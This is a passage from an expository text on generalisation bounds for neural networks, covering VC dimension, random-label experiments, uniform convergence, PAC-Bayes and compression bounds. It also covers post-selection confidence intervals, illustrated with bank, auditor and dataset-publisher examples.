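for some constants c and C. It exceeds the number of weights because one weight can store many answers in its digits, as θ did in the sine rules. In the construction behind the lower limit, the input selects a weight, and the later layers read off its binary digits in blocks of several at a time. Even a simpler version that reads one digit at a time shatters almost ten million points with a million weights and 53 layers.

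Meta's language model Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Weights times layers come to 51 trillion, more than three times the number of tokens, so √(d/n) is about 1.8 even without the logarithm. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 1,400 times as much text. A newer model would reach 0.05 only if its ratio of tokens to weights times layers were about 1,400 times as high. This is a rough guide, since language models are not plain ReLU networks and neighbouring tokens are not independent draws, but correcting for these details would not close a gap of a factor of a thousand.

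### Random labels

The VC dimension describes the worst set of points, so ordinary networks might still be less flexible on ordinary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained the same networks with the same settings on the true labels and with every label replaced by a random one. The table shows the results without explicit regularisation. All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly.

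| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories, without being retuned. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

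Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points, each described by d numbers. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that comes to 103,072 weights, a small fraction of what the networks in the table have.

A class that fits random labels has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so that bound is vacuous too. Uniform stability also fails for any procedure that fits random labels perfectly. The gap of about 90 points on random labels forces γ up to about 0.9, which is too large to explain the Inception network's 14-point gap on true labels. A penalty on the weights and random cropping of the training images raised that network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. Any bound that explains the difference between true and random labels must depend on the data as well as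 the network and the training procedure.

### Bounds that grow with the data

Many theorists responded by bounding only the networks that training tends to reach, for example those whose weights end up near their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter checked two such bounds on networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on handwritten digits one record at a time. The test error fell like n<sup>−0.43</sup>, but the bounds grew like n<sup>0.68</sup>. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third, while the bounds become 6.6 times larger. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more records to fit. This growth was less of a problem when each training step used more records.

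A better choice of class might have solved this, so Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem where no choice does. To get the smallest class a uniform bound could cover, they set aside unlucky samples with total probability δ and keep only the rules that the procedure returns on the remaining samples. The bound must then hold for every pair of a kept rule and a kept sample.

In a version for the bank, each of 10,000 records contains one informative fact and ten million irrelevant ones. The informative fact is 0.02 for an applicant who repays and −0.02 for one who defaults. The irrelevant facts are independent normal draws whose squares add up to about 32 for each applicant. The bank accepts an applicant if a weighted sum of the facts is positive. It starts with every weight at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, which amounts to adding up the records after reversing the signs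 in defaulters' records.

The weight on the informative fact is then 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, so this fact always adds 200 × 0.02 = 4 to the score in the right direction. The irrelevant facts add about 32 in the right direction for an applicant on record, because the weights contain a copy of each record. For a new applicant, they add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Applicants | Typical score in the right direction |
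|---|---|
| On record | 36 |
| New | 4 |
| On record, with the irrelevant facts reversed | −28 |

The rule fits every record in the sample and is wrong about roughly four in 100,000 new applicants. But if we reverse the sign of every irrelevant fact in the sample and leave the informative facts and the outcomes unchanged, the rule gets all 10,000 records wrong. This mirrored sample is exactly as probable as the original, because normal draws are symmetric around zero.

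The bank cannot exclude all such samples, because the mirrored sample is different for each rule and the bank can exclude at most a share δ of samples. At most another δ have an excluded mirror image, so if δ is at most ¼, at least half of all samples remain together with their mirror images. A uniform bound has to cover the rule learned from one of these samples when it is applied to the records in the mirror image. Its margin must therefore be nearly 1, although almost every rule the procedure returns has a true risk close to 0.

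Giving each rule its own margin does not help, because that margin must still cover the rule's mirrored sample. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in this setting. They add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a trained network. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and a network with two layers and 100,000 hidden units had to tell which sphere a point came from. Its test error fell roughly like 1/√n as the number of training points, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. To build the bad sample, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again leaves the distribution unchanged. The network misclassified all of these points. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are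 simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points.

None of this contradicts the fundamental theorem, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Learning a class under every distribution requires uniform convergence, but one procedure can still do well on one distribution for some other reason.

### Rules that look worse than they are

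The bank's rule has a far higher error rate on its mirrored sample than on new cases. A certificate only has to rule out the opposite gap, where a rule does worse on new cases than on its sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not apply to a bound that covers only this second kind of gap, but they reply that existing techniques bound both kinds and that making them one-sided is not easy.

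*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that no example of their kind can exist in one direction. If every rule in the reduced class has a true risk of at most ε, then no rule's true risk can exceed its training error by more than ε, because training error is never negative. This rescues the uniform bound only formally, because constructing such a class requires already knowing that its members have low true risk, which the bound was supposed to establish.

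It is more informative to ask about a class that someone could name without that knowledge, such as all weight vectors up to a certain length. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) studied such a class for linear regression with squared loss in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. The outcome depends on a few informative facts plus noise of variance σ². Each record also contains an enormous number of irrelevant facts, whose variances add up to λ. The learner returns the *minimum-norm interpolator*, the shortest weight vector that fits every record exactly.

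This learner fits the noise by putting tiny weights on the irrelevant facts. For a new case, the contributions of those facts almost cancel. If λ grows more slowly than n, the true risk tends to σ², the lowest possible value, even though the training error is 0.

Zhou and colleagues proved that a two-sided uniform bound over all weight vectors up to the interpolator's length cannot show any learning. They conjectured that a one-sided bound fails as well, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved it in 2026. Their proof finds a direction, mixing informative and irrelevant facts, in which the average squared score on the records falls short of its true average by about √(λ/n). The squared length of the interpolator is about σ²n/λ. Multiplying the two gives a worst gap of order

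$$\sigma^2\sqrt{n/\lambda},$$

which grows without limit. With 10,000 records and λ = 100, it is about ten times σ², while the rule that the learner returns has a true risk close to σ².

Zhou and colleagues use a different restriction, which does work. They keep only the short weight vectors that fit the actual sample perfectly, and they bound the true risk of all of them at once. For the shortest such vector, the bound tends to σ². It loosens gradually for longer ones, so a rule that fits every record with weights 10% longer than necessary has a true risk at most about 21% above σ². The restriction also removes the pairings that caused trouble in the bank's example, since a rule that errs on a mirrored sample does not belong to the class for that sample. So "uniform convergence" succeeds in this problem if the class may depend on the training errors, and fails otherwise.

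### Explaining a rule through its neighbour

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, leave the learned rule f outside the class and apply the uniform bound to a similar rule g, the *surrogate*. They split the gap into three parts:

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)=\big[R(f)-R(g)\big]+\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[\hat R(g)-\hat R(f)\big].$$

A uniform bound over the possible surrogates controls the middle part, and other arguments have to control the rest.

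In the bank's example, g could keep the weight of 200 on the informative fact and set the other ten million to zero. This rule never errs, and the class of rules with a single weight is small enough for a uniform bound over it to be narrow. The difference in true risk between f and g, about 0.004 percentage points, can be calculated directly from the normal distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified rule and objected that a bound for g does not fully explain why f generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence then leaves part of the explanation out, and their method identifies that part.

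Their main application is linear regression with more weights than records. The surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator of the same records with the noise removed from the outcomes. Nobody can compute it because the noise is unknown, but the proof requires only that it exist. Under conditions on the variances that Peter Bartlett and colleagues had shown to make interpolation harmless, the worst gap among these surrogates tends to zero. By contrast, no class that contains the actual interpolator with probability above 2/3 can have a two-sided margin that stays below 1.5σ². Using the surrogate adds its training error, which equals the average squared noise, to the bound.

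### Bounds below 100%

While this debate went on, other researchers tried to compute an error bound below 100% for a real network. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy succeeded in 2017 with PAC-Bayes. Their network had about 471,000 weights and sorted 55,000 handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They searched for the distribution over weights that made the bound as small as possible, and got a bound of 16.1%. The test error was 3.4%. When they trained on random labels, the same method gave a vacuous bound of 135%, so it distinguished real labels from random ones, which Rademacher complexity does not. But the guarantee covers a network that redraws its weights at random for each prediction, not the original one.

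In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to bound the error of a network on ImageNet. If a network still works after it is compressed into fewer bits, the Occam bound applies to the compressed version. Their upper limit on the error was a little over 96%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 categories.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, start from the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights, drawn before training, fits every label in the sample. For a rule that fits the sample, their bound on the true risk is, apart from small terms,

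$$1-e^{-\ln(1/P)/n}.$$

If the probability P that a random network fits 10,000 records is e<sup>−1000</sup>, the limit on the error is 9.5%. If the outcomes are coin tosses, P averages 2<sup>−n</sup> over all possible outcomes for n records, so the limit is typically 50% or more, as it should be. In over 1,000 experiments with 19 network designs and five image datasets, the bound was not vacuous and followed the actual error well when the researchers changed the data, the design or the sample size. It cannot distinguish between training algorithms, and estimating such tiny probabilities takes approximations, which makes the bound less rigorous.

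Language models raise two further difficulties: their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the next token, has no upper limit, and tokens in a document depend on one another. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues addressed both in 2024. They mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions, which limits the loss, and treated whole documents as the independent records. For models the size of GPT-2, with weights restricted so that they compress well, they obtained a bound of about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing among the 50,257 possible tokens.

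Later that year they switched to treating each token as a data point. Their new bound concerns the loss on each token given the text before it, so the tokens need not be independent. It was non-vacuous for compressed models with up to 70 billion weights.

A rough calculation shows why size alone is no obstacle. Suppose a developer trains on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for spending a computing budget well, and can store each weight in two bits. The Occam margin is then

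$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{2\times 20}}\approx 0.19$$

of the range of the loss, for a model of any size. The VC bound gives no such result because it also grows with depth and allows weights with unlimited digits.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Marc Finzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that offers a reason why larger models should do better. It depends on the number of weights per token, the variance of the loss and the damage done by rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits. As compute-optimal models grow, weights per token stay constant but the other two quantities fall, so the bound shrinks. The bound covers prediction of the next token in text like the training text, but not what happens after further training or how well a model answers questions.

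### How many directions does a layer use?

Li and Xu apply their pointwise dimension to fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer before. Let layer l have d<sub>l</sub> units, with d<sub>0</sub> the number of facts in each record. Let r<sub>l</sub> be the *effective rank* of the inputs to layer l, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably across the n records. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and under simplifying conditions, Li and Xu bound the gap for every setting of the weights at once by

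$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_0+d_1)\,r_1+(d_1+d_2)\,r_2+\dots+(d_{L-1}+d_L)\,r_L}{n}}.$$

If the outputs of a layer with 1,000 units lie almost on a line, the layer's effective rank is about 1. Directions with very little variation count as only a fraction of a dimension, so the effective rank can be below 1.

Take ten layers of weights, each joining 1,000 units to 1,000 units, and 50,000 records. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

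| Effective rank of each layer | Bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |

The network has ten million weights in every row, so √(W/n) would be 14. The formula therefore gives a useful value only if the outputs are extremely concentrated.

In Li and Xu's experiments, most layers of a ResNet, a common kind of image network, had an effective rank near zero after training on CIFAR-10. The effective ranks fell during training, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum led to networks with low complexity by this measure. Wider networks had lower effective ranks and a lower bound. This is a strong result because doubling the width doubles the factor d<sub>l</sub> + d<sub>l−1</sub>, so the effective rank must more than halve for the bound to shrink. Bounds based on the number of weights increase with width.

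The bound is hard to compute from the training records alone because Li and Xu's unconditional theorem measures the outputs partly on the unknown distribution. A version that uses only the records requires the important directions in the sample to match those in the distribution closely enough. Li and Xu leave open how to derive this condition from natural properties of the outputs, and suggest splitting the sample as an alternative. Until somebody settles this, a value computed only from the training records shows how the complexity changes with width or training time, but is not a proven generalisation bound for a network.

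### What would count as an explanation?

Testing a network on new data gives a far tighter guarantee on its error than any of these bounds, so the reason to compute a bound from the training data is to learn why the network generalises. Researchers disagree about what such an explanation requires.

Valle-Pérez and Louis want a bound to meet seven requirements. It should follow the actual error as the data, sample size, network design and training algorithm change, and it should be close to that error, quick to compute and rigorous. Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements show why a small value would not be enough, since a bound that rises with more data is based on the wrong cause, however small it is.

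Michael Gastpar and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, proved that when the class can fit any outcomes, no bound computed only from the records and the learned rule can be close to the true risk for every distribution. The same records and rule can arise in one world where the rule is nearly always right and in another where it is often wrong. The bound has the same value in both worlds, so it is either loose in the first or false in the second. Even a bound that also uses the training algorithm cannot be close to the true risk for every distribution if the algorithm learns well in this setting. A bound could still be tight on photographs or on English text, but it would have to build in some assumption about them.

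Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that little about neural networks needs a new theory. His position paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends combining a very flexible class with a soft preference for simple rules, a combination that the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds already cover. Like a large neural network, a high-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on the higher powers can fit pure noise, yet it generalises well when the data have a simple structure.

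Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of the learned rule. A classical theorem connects the simplicity of a class with a small gap. The newer accounts instead use "simplicity" for a property of a single rule, such as short weights or a short description. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects these properties with generalisation, so the explanations rely on a substantial unstated assumption.

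The Occam bound gives rules with short codes a small margin under any code fixed in advance, even one that gives the absurd surname rules the shortest codes. Wilson's bounds are therefore valid certificates, and they show that a trained network is far less complex than its number of weights suggests. But they do not explain why a rule with a short code should fit real photographs or text, or why training should find it.

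Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weights computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. This is some evidence about why training might find such functions, because a wide network whose weights were drawn at random until it fitted the data would probably behave like a narrow one. Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, however, and how far it has the same bias is still unclear.

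## When is a guarantee for every decision worth its price?

A uniform bound over everything a large neural network could learn is usually vacuous, but a uniform bound over ten options is far tighter. Statisticians have measured how much a uniform guarantee, which they call *simultaneous*, widens confidence intervals, and have compared these intervals with ones guaranteed only for the selected option.

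Suppose the bank tries ten repayment plans on separate random groups of borrowers. Each estimated repayment rate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of one percentage point. The bank adopts the plan with the highest estimate and wants a 95% confidence interval for that plan's true rate. For a plan chosen in advance, the interval would be the estimate ±1.96 points. If all ten plans are equally good, the same interval around the highest estimate covers the true rate with probability only 0.975<sup>10</sup>, or 78%. With 50 equally good plans, the probability is 28%. With two, it is still 95%, because the higher of two estimates is more likely than a single estimate to be over 1.96 points too high, but much less likely to be that far too low.

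### Intervals that allow any choice

A simultaneous interval is wide enough to cover all the plans at once, so it remains valid however the bank chooses among them. It is ±2.80 points for ten plans and ±3.28 points for 50.

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, applied this idea to regression, where an analyst tries many sets of explanatory facts and reports one. The coefficient of income has a different meaning in a model that also includes age, so each fact has a separate coefficient for every possible set of other facts in the model. With 20 facts there are 20 × 2<sup>19</sup>, or about 10.5 million, coefficients. The proof is that the largest error among the reported coefficients, measured in standard errors, cannot exceed the largest error among all of them.

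The guarantee widens the interval less than the number of coefficients suggests, because the coefficients share much of their error. If the noise is normal with a known variance, the 95% interval for 20 facts is ±3.0 standard errors when the facts are uncorrelated. Correlated facts need a wider interval, but it stays below ±5.6. As the number of facts d grows, the half-width grows like √(2 ln d) at best and like √d at worst. An analyst who commits in advance to models with at most three facts has only 3,820 coefficients to cover, and a union bound limits the half-width to 4.4. Discarding facts without looking at the outcomes does not require a wider interval.

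Ignoring the selection sometimes reduces coverage only slightly. In one scenario in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014), uncorrected 95% intervals had a minimum coverage of about 91%, compared with about 96% for the intervals of Berk and colleagues.

### Intervals for the winner alone

If the bank always picks the plan with the highest estimate, it can use that rule to compute a *conditional interval* for the winner's true rate. Given that a plan won, and given the runner-up's estimate, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's estimate. The interval contains every true rate for which the winner's actual estimate falls outside the most extreme 2.5% at either end of this distribution. Lee, Sun and colleagues developed the method in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) for the lasso, a form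 of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

The table compares the widths of the two intervals for the ten plans, in percentage points. An uncorrected interval is 3.9 points wide.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Simultaneous | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

With a clear winner, conditioning on the selection adds almost no width to the interval. But if the best plan shows a repayment rate of 70.0% and the runner-up 69.9%, the conditional interval runs from 33% to 71%, while the simultaneous one runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. The conditional interval extends so low because a plan with a very low true rate, if its estimate beat the runner-up's at all, would probably beat it only narrowly, so a narrow win is compatible with such a rate. If all ten plans are equally good, the winner's lead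 averages only about half a point.

Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that an interval of this kind has infinite expected length whenever the distribution is cut off on one side. In the example, the width for small leads is about 3.7 divided by the lead, so halving the lead doubles the width and roughly halves the probability of a lead that small. Leads between 0.1 and 0.05, between 0.05 and 0.025, and so on therefore each add about the same amount to the average width, and because there are infinitely many such ranges, the average is infinite. This holds even if one plan is truly far ahead, although very wide intervals are then rare.

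Lee and colleagues proposed two intervals for the lasso. Kivaranovic and Leeb found that the easier one to compute always has infinite expected length. In their simulations, the other usually did too, unless the lasso kept nearly all the variables or nearly none. The 99.9th percentile of the interval's length is about ten times the 99th percentile. Intervals that condition on less information can be much shorter but are harder to compute. Adding random noise to the selection step also shortens the intervals but makes the selection worse.

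Covering only the winning plan can require a wider interval than covering all ten, because a conditional guarantee must hold separately for each plan that could win, including one that wins by a fluke. Suppose there are only two plans, with true rates of 66% and 70%. The worse one wins in about one sample in 430. In those samples, the simultaneous interval covers its true rate only about half the time, while the conditional interval covers it 95% of the time. A bank that needs only 95% coverage on average over all samples does not need the conditional guarantee.

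### A clear winner and a crowded field

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, recommend a *hybrid* interval unless someone specifically needs the conditional guarantee. It starts from a simultaneous interval with a smaller failure probability, such as 0.5%, and conditions on the winner and on the truth lying inside that interval. For the ten plans, it could never be wider than 7.0 points. In the 2021 version's simulations with 2, 10 and 50 options, conditional intervals had a shorter median length than simultaneous ones whenever the best option was more than four standard errors ahead of the rest. With 50 options, the hybrid's median length was shorter than the simultaneous interval's in every case they tried.

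They also applied the methods to JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The San Jose programme raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500, while the effects elsewhere were small. When the government tried to copy the programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the estimate for the best-performing site was too high about 85% of the time, and uncorrected 95% intervals covered the true effect about 80% of the time. But in the actual data, San Jose's estimate was so far above the others that the conditional and hybrid intervals were close to the uncorrected one. The simultaneous interval was much wider. Andrews and colleagues conclude that selection alone cannot explain the failure to replicate.

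Their other application concerned neighbourhoods where children from poor families grow up to earn more. In each of the 50 largest American commuting zones, they selected the neighbourhoods with the highest estimates of these later earnings and asked how much better they were than the places where families with housing vouchers already lived.

| Method | Average estimated gain (percentile points of income) | Average interval width |
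|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Splitting the data avoids all these corrections but leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing a site using half the data reduced the average true effect at the chosen site by more than 25%.

### Covering only the plans that could have won

Simultaneous confidence intervals widen with every option added, even one that had no real chance of being chosen. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) corrects only for the options that could plausibly have been chosen.

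For the plan with the highest estimate, their method first uses a small part ν of the failure probability α to set a margin q, so that all the estimates are within q of their true rates, except with probability at most ν. It then considers every set of true rates within q of the estimates, and every set of estimates within q of those rates, so each estimate can move by at most 2q. A losing plan could have won only if its estimate is within 4q of the winner's, because its estimate could rise by 2q while the winner's fell by 2q. Finally, the method computes an ordinary simultaneous interval over the plans that could have won, with failure probability α − ν.

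The contenders depend on the data, so the proof compares them with a fixed set, which contains every plan that could win when the estimates are within q of the true rates. The estimates are that close with probability at least 1 − ν. When they are, the winner is in the fixed set and every plan in that set is a contender. An interval designed for the fixed set fails with probability at most α − ν, and the interval built from the contenders is then at least as wide. A refined version of the method never gives a wider interval than the full simultaneous one.

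Suppose the bank tries 1,000 plans and all but three are more than 19 points behind the winner. With α = 0.05 and ν = 0.005, the interval is ±2.4 points, compared with ±4.0 for a guarantee that covers all 1,000 plans at once. Any plan within 18.3 points of the winner counts as a contender, so the method helps most when many of the options are obviously bad.

The argument also works for decision rules. If the vendor's best rule errs on 20% of 10,000 records and 990 of the other 999 err on more than 30.2%, Hoeffding's margin falls from 0.023 to 0.017. Zrnic and Fithian extend the argument to infinite classes, where only the rules with nearly the lowest training error count towards the complexity. But the constants are large. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 10,000 records, every rule within about 63 percentage points of the lowest training error still counts under the growth-function bound.

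Conditional intervals also depend on the normal distribution. When Zrnic and Fithian simulated bounded, non-normal data, conditional and hybrid intervals based on a normal approximation could cover the truth much less often than their nominal rate, especially when many options were close. The simultaneous and locally simultaneous intervals did not have this problem, because they used margins valid for any bounded data. Even on normal data, simultaneous-type intervals can be shorter than rival intervals. *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (2016) found that they often were, in scenarios designed for the rivals.

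The conditional, hybrid and locally simultaneous methods all require the bank to state its selection rule in advance. The case for full simultaneity is strongest when nobody can state the rule beforehand.

### Many users of one dataset

The neighbourhood estimates came from a public dataset. Housing authorities in Seattle and King County used such estimates to decide where to encourage families with vouchers to move. Other authorities could use them with different budgets and priorities, so the publisher cannot know how each will choose.

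Suppose the dataset has 70,000 neighbourhoods with independent normal errors. A margin of ±5.0 standard errors covers all of them at once, so the publisher can print it next to each estimate and let readers choose neighbourhoods however they like. This margin is about two and a half times as wide as an uncorrected interval. For an average over many neighbourhoods, it is wider than necessary because the errors partly cancel.

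If each authority instead states its own selection rule and computes its own hybrid interval, the intervals can be narrower, but the guarantee is weaker. With 50 authorities and 95% intervals, up to 2.5 intervals will miss on average. The *false coverage rate*, which *TwinPoSI* (2026) defines as the expected proportion of reported intervals that miss, is still at most 5%. Whether that is enough depends on whether good decisions elsewhere can offset a single bad one.

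Holding out data helps little here. The publisher could release half of the families' records and use the other half to certify one choice by each of 50 authorities. The margin would be ±4.6 of the original standard errors, barely below ±5.0, and the authorities would have to choose from noisier estimates. Authorities that choose after seeing those results would need new data or one of the protections for reused test sets. A rule-specific bound needs no held-out data. If the publisher reserves half of the failure probability for the 1,000 neighbourhoods that authorities are most likely to consider, the margin is ±4.2 for those and ±5.1 for the rest.

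### The objective changes after the data are in

Berk and colleagues give the example of an analyst who drops a variable from the model at the end because its predictive benefit does not justify the cost of collecting it. This step was not part of any formal selection procedure, but simultaneous intervals remain valid because they already cover the smaller model.

The bank may also change its mind about costs. Suppose it first counts a default as 1 and a lost customer as 0.2, then raises the cost of a lost customer to 0.5 after seeing the results. A uniform bound for the original loss does not cover the new one. But the bank can prepare for such a change by bounding two quantities for each rule: the share of applicants it wrongly accepts and the share it wrongly rejects. For the vendor's 1,000 rules and 10,000 records, all 2,000 shares are within 0.024 of their recorded values with probability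 at least 95%. If the two kinds of error cost a and b, the average cost of every rule is then within 0.024(a + b) of its recorded value, for all choices of a and b at once. With the original costs this margin is 0.029, compared with 0.023 if the bank had committed itself to those costs in advance.

The guarantee covers only quantities the bank listed in advance. If management starts to care about how long applicants wait for an answer, the bank needs another bound.

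Held-out records are better if management settles the objective before the test, since 10,000 records give a margin of 0.0136 for the final rule. They are worse if each test result prompts another change, because five rounds with a fresh batch of 2,000 records each give a margin of 0.036. A rule-specific bound with a prior that favours short rules suits the analyst who drops facts from the rule, because the margin narrows as the rule gets shorter.

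### An auditor checks every subgroup

An auditor wants to know whether the bank's rule treats some group of applicants much worse than others. The auditor has 10,000 records that were not used in training, so the rule does not depend on them. But the auditor will search these records for the group with the most errors, so the choice of group will depend on them.

Suppose the records contain 20 yes-or-no facts, and a group is any set of applicants who share given answers to at most three of them. There are 9,921 such groups. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the margin for a group with m members on record is

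$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 9{,}921/0.05)}{2m}}.$$

For a group of 1,250, the margin is 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 if the auditor had named that group in advance. For a group of 100, it is 25 points, which is too wide to be much use.

The auditor could instead find the worst group on half of the records and test it on the other half. With about 625 members of that group in the test half, the margin is 5.4 points. This is enough to show that the bank treats one particular group badly, but clearing the bank requires showing that no group has an error rate above some limit. That is a claim about every group, so the auditor needs a uniform or rule-specific bound for it, however much data there is.

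Giving broad groups a larger share of the failure probability narrows their margins. If a third of it is split among the groups defined by one fact, a third among those defined by two, and a third among those defined by three, the margin for a one-fact group of 5,000 falls from 3.6 to 2.9 points, while the margin for a three-fact group of 1,250 rises only from 7.2 to 7.5.

Zrnic and Fithian study a similar problem, in which researchers estimate a treatment's effect in many subgroups, such as age groups, and report every subgroup whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Their correction accounts for the groups above the threshold and those not far below it. The auditor could use it to report every group with a recorded error rate above 25%. If, for simplicity, every group has 1,250 members and only 50 groups have recorded error rates above 9.4%, the margin falls from 7.2 to 5.6 percentage points.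 The auditor must fix the threshold in advance, and the guarantee again covers only the reported groups.

If the family of groups is infinite but has a finite VC dimension d, the bound depends on d instead of the number of groups. For a fixed rule, the sets of wrongly judged applicants in each group have a VC dimension of at most d. The estimated share of all applicants who belong to a group and are wrongly judged is therefore accurate to order √(d/n) for every group at once. The error rate within a group is this share divided by the group's share of all applicants, so small groups again have wide margins.

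### The person choosing gains from a good result

An analyst who wants a striking finding can search for the model with the most significant coefficient, which Berk and colleagues call *significance hunting*. Suppose none of 20 uncorrelated facts has any effect. With uncorrected intervals, the analyst finds at least one "significant" coefficient with probability 64%. With the simultaneous half-width of 3.0 standard errors, the probability is 5%. Any smaller half-width would raise it above 5%, because the analyst always reports the coefficient with the largest error. *Inference post region selection* (2025) points out that the same holds in other settings if nothing is known about the selection, since an adversary can choose a model whose interval is wrong.

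Conditional and locally simultaneous intervals are only as reliable as the analyst's account of how the choice was made. Zrnic and Fithian acknowledge that full simultaneity is more robust when readers cannot see what the researcher did. Berk and colleagues suspect that in much applied work researchers look at the data more than they report, and doubt the value of ever narrower intervals that are valid only under strict conditions.

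Held-out data that the vendor has never seen protect the bank at least as well as a uniform bound, and they give a narrower margin for a single submitted rule. But somebody other than the vendor has to keep the records and run the test, and the bank must not let the vendor keep resubmitting until the score improves. A rule-specific bound works only if the vendor hands over the prior before seeing the data.

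A simultaneous guarantee also requires the margin to account for every rule the vendor tried. A vendor who tried a million ready-made rules on the bank's records could submit the best 1,000 and claim the margin for 1,000. The bank can guard against this by assuming a million rules from the start, which widens the margin only from 0.023 to 0.030. The wider margin does not cover rules that the vendor built from the test results, as in the voting attack on reused test sets. No margin helps if the vendor has removed inconvenient records from the sample.
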